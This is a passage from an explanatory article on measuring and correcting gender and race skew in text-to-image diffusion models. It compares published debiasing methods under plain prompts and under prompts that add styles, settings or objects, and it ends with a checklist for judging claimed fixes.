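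They also aimed for photorealistic pictures, so it isn't clear what happens when a user asks for a painting. The model may have learned to show women as lawyers in any style, or only in photographs.

### Why equal totals leave skewed combinations

Consider an invented training set with 1,000 women and 1,000 men among its lawyers.

| Pictures of lawyers | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
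| Office photographs | 700 | 500 | 58% |
| Courtroom photographs | 290 | 310 | 48% |
| Baroque paintings | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A count for the word "lawyer" would show no skew. But the closest examples to "a Baroque painting of a lawyer" are in the third row, where 95% of the lawyers are men. The skew that the developer corrected under the plain prompt could therefore return when the user names the style.

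Balancing the third row is possible, but each option has a drawback. Deleting 180 of the men would leave only 20 Baroque lawyers. Giving each of the ten women 19 times the weight of a man would keep all the pictures, but the model might then copy those ten portraits. Synthetic paintings would add variety, but they would also reproduce the way the generator already depicts Baroque women.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. The 146 professions in the audit by Luccioni and colleagues and the 19 styles in StyleGender make 2,774 pairs. Combining each pair with ten settings gives 27,740 combinations, and each needs enough pictures of women and men, even before adding age or ethnicity. Most would have few or no real pictures. A developer can realistically balance only the common pairs and has to hope that the model generalises to the others.

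Even with equal numbers in every combination, differences in presentation would remain. In StyleGender's paintings, there were cues to gender throughout the picture, including in its average colour. Adding more paintings of women to such a collection doesn't change the colours painters used for them. Removing every cue would also remove much of the style.

The text encoder also limits how much changing the data can help, because training usually leaves the encoder unchanged. Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small model, and their results suggest that skewed embeddings can skew the output even when the training pictures are balanced.

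### Correcting a finished model

Retraining a large model is costly, so most published fixes adjust a finished one. They are useful for comparison because their developers have tested them on a wider range of prompts than the data-level fixes. Many report the gap between the shares of men and women:

$$B = |\text{share of women} - \text{share of men}|$$

A gap of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means everyone has the same gender. A gap of 0.5 means a 75 to 25 split.

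In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own output. For each prompt, the model makes a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. A program then picks which faces to change so that the batch matches a target, such as half women, with the smallest total change. Training pushes those faces towards their new group and penalises other changes to the picture.

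They tuned the text encoder on 1,000 occupations, using the template "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". On 50 new occupations, the average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.16 when they corrected gender and race together. Part of the remaining 0.16 is due to chance, because with 60 pictures per prompt even a perfectly balanced model would show an average gap of about 0.10.

Tuning the denoising network gave a similar score, but it could do so by exploiting the classifier's errors. The classifier assigned some of the new faces one gender where people would see the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the text side, and they used separate classifiers for the final evaluation.

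*LightFair* also corrects the text encoder, but without generating new pictures at each training step. It moves an occupation's embedding until it is equally close to the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman in that job. To protect image quality, the original encoder guides the first quarter of denoising and the corrected one guides the rest. In version 1.5, the gap fell from 0.73 to 0.30.

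Other methods edit the attention layers, where the prompt acts on the picture. Unified Concept Editing changes the weights of these layers once, for a list of known concepts. Entanglement-Free Attention, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, instead picks a group at random for each new picture. A small added network then determines where in the picture to strengthen that group's features. Training uses outlines of the people in the pictures so that the network learns to leave the background unchanged.

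Some corrections run only during sampling. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) describes SelfDebias, which needs no list of groups. The method generates 2,000 pictures from one prompt, sorts them into clusters by appearance, and steers each new batch towards an even spread over the clusters. With clusters learned from "a photo of a person", it cut the gap for librarians from 0.86 to 0.06 and for doctors from 0.78 to 0.18.

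Without a list of groups, though, the method may even out differences that nobody considers unfair. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", Vardhana and colleagues reduced the scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32. Image quality can also suffer. When they balanced finer clusters to cover race and age, a standard measure of distance from real pictures (lower is better) rose from 72 to 87.

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the encoded prompt while the picture forms. CLIP repeatedly compares a rough preview with phrases such as "a male person" and "a female person", and the program shifts the encoded prompt towards the chosen phrase. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this lowered the gender gap from 0.85 to 0.26. Most of the improvement came from repeating the adjustment, since a single early one had almost no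 effect. The main test covered only one template and six professions, so it is weak evidence about other wordings. CLIP might also give higher scores to pictures with stereotyped signs of gender, such as long hair or make-up, because they make a face easier to recognise as a woman's.

The simplest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested sentences such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender", and the gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.56.

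### When the prompt adds a style

Shen and colleagues also gave their corrected model a prompt that named an artistic medium: "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The gender correction largely held, although they had tuned the model with only the photo template. The gender gap fell from 0.80 to 0.23, or from a split of about 90/10 to about 62/38.

It was much weaker for race. The score, which is the average gap in share between every pair of four groups, fell only from 0.45 to 0.31. If one group dominated and the other three split the rest equally, the dominant group's share of the pictures would have dropped from about 93% to 72%. For a plain prompt about an electronics repairer, the same model's score fell from 0.48 to 0.10, equivalent to a drop from about 97% to 40%.

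This is one prompt, and Shen and colleagues published no result for the philosopher prompt without "Oil painting", so the subject could explain part of the difference. The classifiers were also trained on photographs of faces and may be less reliable on painted ones.

A broader test used 40 occupation prompts of varying style and context from LAION's aesthetic collection, including one about a bartender mixing a mint julep at a particular hotel. The fine-tuned model's average gender gap was 0.32, twice its gap under plain prompts, and its race score was 0.30, compared with 0.09 under plain prompts. It was still the most balanced of the models tested, since Unified Concept Editing and the added instruction both left a gender gap of 0.51.

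To compare such results, it helps to calculate how much of a correction remains when the prompt becomes richer:

$$R = \frac{B_{\text{rich, before}} - B_{\text{rich, after}}}{B_{\text{plain, before}} - B_{\text{plain, after}}}$$

If $R$ is 1, the correction is as large under the rich prompts as under the plain ones, and if $R$ is 0, it disappears under the rich prompts.

*LightFair* lowered the gap by 0.43 under its template but by only 0.13 (from 0.61 to 0.48) on 30 freely worded prompts from the same LAION collection, so $R$ is about 0.3. Shen and colleagues also tuned a model on several kinds of prompts at once. This lowered the gender gap by 0.44 for plain occupations and by 0.10 for occupations with a style or context, so $R$ is about 0.2. For race, $R$ is about 0.6.

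The gender gap for the prompts with a style or context started at only 0.41, so there was less to correct. This lowers $R$, but it can't explain all of the loss, because a gap of 0.31 remained.

### When the prompt adds a setting

Park, Lee and colleagues compared five corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 36 occupations and 160 pictures of each. The plain prompts were phrases like "photo of a nurse", sometimes with "headshot" or "portrait" instead of "photo". The richer prompts added a suitable setting, such as a hospital. The last column gives $R$, calculated from the published gaps.

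| Correction | Gap, plain prompts | Gap, with a setting | Correction remaining ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning against a classifier | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

(Concept Algebra removes a gender direction from the network's noise estimates, and Interpret Diffusion adds a learned gender direction to its internal activity.)

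The uncorrected model was equally skewed whether or not the prompt named a setting, so any difference between the two after correction can be attributed to the correction. Four corrections lost some of their effect when the prompt named a setting. Entanglement-Free Attention lost none for gender and very little for race, where its score rose from 0.04 to 0.06.

The third correction in the table is the method by Shen and colleagues, which left a gap of 0.16 to 0.23 in their own tests. Here it left a gap of 0.48 even under plain prompts. These prompts left out "the face of" and "a person", so part of the correction may have depended on the wording used in tuning. The two studies also used different classifiers.

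### When the prompt adds an object or a colour

*How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) tested prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Adding an object to the prompt changed the skew of the uncorrected model. A briefcase made images of secretaries more balanced, while a scarf raised the bias score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9. Hat colour also mattered, with green hats increasing the skew for assistants and reducing it for farmers and guards.

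They then tested four corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 200 pictures per occupation. Each cell below gives the score for plain prompts, then the score for prompts with an added object or colour. A score of 0 means equal shares.

| Correction | CEO | Mechanic | Nurse | Secretary | Average, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
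| SelfDisc | 0.17 → 0.37 | 0.09 → 0.42 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Context Bias Control | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

The bias returned most clearly with DGDebias, which guides the sampler towards a target distribution. It balanced images of CEOs almost perfectly, but adding an object or colour to the prompt brought back most of the skew. For nurses and mechanics, the corrected model was more skewed under these more detailed prompts than the uncorrected one.

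SelfDisc and DGDebias hardly lowered average bias even under plain prompts, so the averages can't show much bias returning when prompts combine several elements. Li and colleagues conclude that existing corrections fail under such prompts, but the evidence for re-emergence comes from particular occupations.

SelfDisc and Interpret Diffusion are two names for the same published method. It left an average gap of 0.26 in the test by Park, Lee and colleagues but a score of 0.62 here, although both teams used version 1.5 and the same list of 36 occupations. The uncorrected model scored about the same in both tests, so a difference in scale probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The prompts, settings or implementation must matter a great deal, and a correction's published result from one test may not predict how it performs elsewhere.

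FairQueue kept the shares balanced under both kinds of prompt, but many of its pictures no longer showed the profession, and its doctors looked much like its assistants. Its pictures scored 0.33 for how well they matched plain prompts, compared with 0.74 for the original model's.

Context Bias Control, the method that Li and colleagues propose, scored 0.68 on the same measure. It removes the part of a word's embedding $c$ that lies along the direction for a gender, $s$:

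$$c^* = c - \frac{\langle c, s\rangle}{\langle s, s\rangle}\,s$$

At each step, the program checks which gender the partly formed picture leans toward and adds back some of what was removed for the other gender. Removing too much can erase the person from the picture. When Li and colleagues removed the "woman" direction from all the words in "an assistant" and "a pink hat", the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. They suggest this is because the embedding of "woman" also contains the idea of a human being.

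### Why some corrections hold

Entanglement-Free Attention chooses the person's group separately for each picture, and Context Bias Control keeps checking the picture as it forms, so neither needs every association corrected in advance. Fine-tuning and one-time edits change what the model associates with particular words, so a new word can bring in an association the developer never corrected. This probably explains much of the difference, although nobody has compared the two approaches with everything else held fixed. It would also explain why the prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues could bring a skew back in a fine-tuned model.

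The drawback of choosing a group at random is that the system must detect when the prompt already specifies one, as in "a portrait of my grandmother". A historical scene may also call for unequal group shares. Balanced shares under a detailed prompt are therefore a success only if the prompt left the group open.

None of the tests with settings, objects or colours used an artistic style. Bias may be harder to correct when the prompt names a style than when it adds a hat, because a style affects the whole picture and brings its own conventions for clothing and pose. The oil painting of a philosopher shows that a correction can carry over to a painting, but not how often it does.

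### Overcorrection and new stereotypes

A correction can push a model past its target, as happened with the fine-tuned version 1.5 (61% women). *LightFair* reports that Fair Diffusion, the method by Friedrich and colleagues that adds a random gender instruction for known occupations, raised the gap from 0.73 to 0.79, and suggests overcorrection as a possible reason. But the measure ignores direction, so the original skew may have grown instead. Publishing the share of women for each occupation would show which happened.

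Correcting one attribute can also shift another. When Shen and colleagues corrected gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20% to 15%. They added a target of 25% older people, and the model reached it on average while keeping the gender and race corrections. Correcting race alone raised the gender gap slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74.

A correction can balance how often each group appears while worsening how some groups are portrayed. Using the prompt "face of successful man with his house", Park, Lee and colleagues found that two earlier corrections produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the houses, so that some groups appeared with poor or run-down homes. An audit that counted only faces would have recorded an improvement. Entanglement-Free Attention changed the man but left the house nearly as it was.

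Users who try to correct a skew through the prompt run into similar problems. For *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists try to depict people they expected Stable Diffusion 3 to stereotype. One asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting polished young white women. Adding "Japanese" changed the researcher, but it also changed the bright office to one where it was dark outside, which the artist linked to a stereotype about overwork.

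Another artist described a tired café owner and varied only her background. The blonde woman smiled and posed despite being described as tired, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and busy. De Groote and Riccio call these secondary biases, because they appear when a user tries to remove the first bias.

The artists also tried to exclude features. One wrote "No glasses", "No white person" and "No pretty face", but the model drew them anyway. A likely reason is that the words "glasses" and "white" still enter the encoded prompt. Describing what should appear worked better, though it took many attempts. An artist who wanted a clothed gay man succeeded only after describing him in winter clothes in the mountains.

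Even a word for clothing can bring in a style. The prompt "A realistic Japanese girl in a kimono" produced anime pictures, while "a girl in Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic one. The artist still thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

These sessions show the kinds of problems users encounter, but not how common they are. Each artist made at most ten pictures, and every change to the prompt produced an entirely new image, so a dark window or a missing smile could be due to chance. Repeating the café prompts with 100 fixed seeds would show which differences come from the wording of the prompt.

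### Judging a claimed fix

Most reports of a fix give only an average result for the prompts the developer had in mind. That isn't enough to show whether the fix will work in ordinary use.

- Test the original and the corrected model on the same prompts with the same seeds. A gap of 0.3 under a style prompt means little if the gap before the correction is unknown.
- Use styles, media and periods that played no part in the tuning, and report each one separately. Include the plain subject and the subject with only the medium, such as "a painting of a lawyer".
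- Generate enough pictures. Detecting a return from 50% to 65% men with 80% probability takes about 170 pictures for each prompt and model.
- Report the share of each group as well as the absolute gap, so that an overcorrection is visible. Count combinations such as older Black women too.
- Compare how the groups look. Clothing, pose, lighting and surroundings should not become more stereotyped as the shares become more equal.
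- Label the pictures with a classifier that had no role in the correction. People should check a sample from each group and style, especially the painted faces.
- Repeat the test with several samplers, step counts and guidance scales.
- Check that the pictures still show the profession and the style, and compare their quality between groups.
- Ask for particular people, such as "a woman lawyer" or "an elderly male nurse". A fix that overrides these requests has replaced a skewed default with a model that users can't direct.
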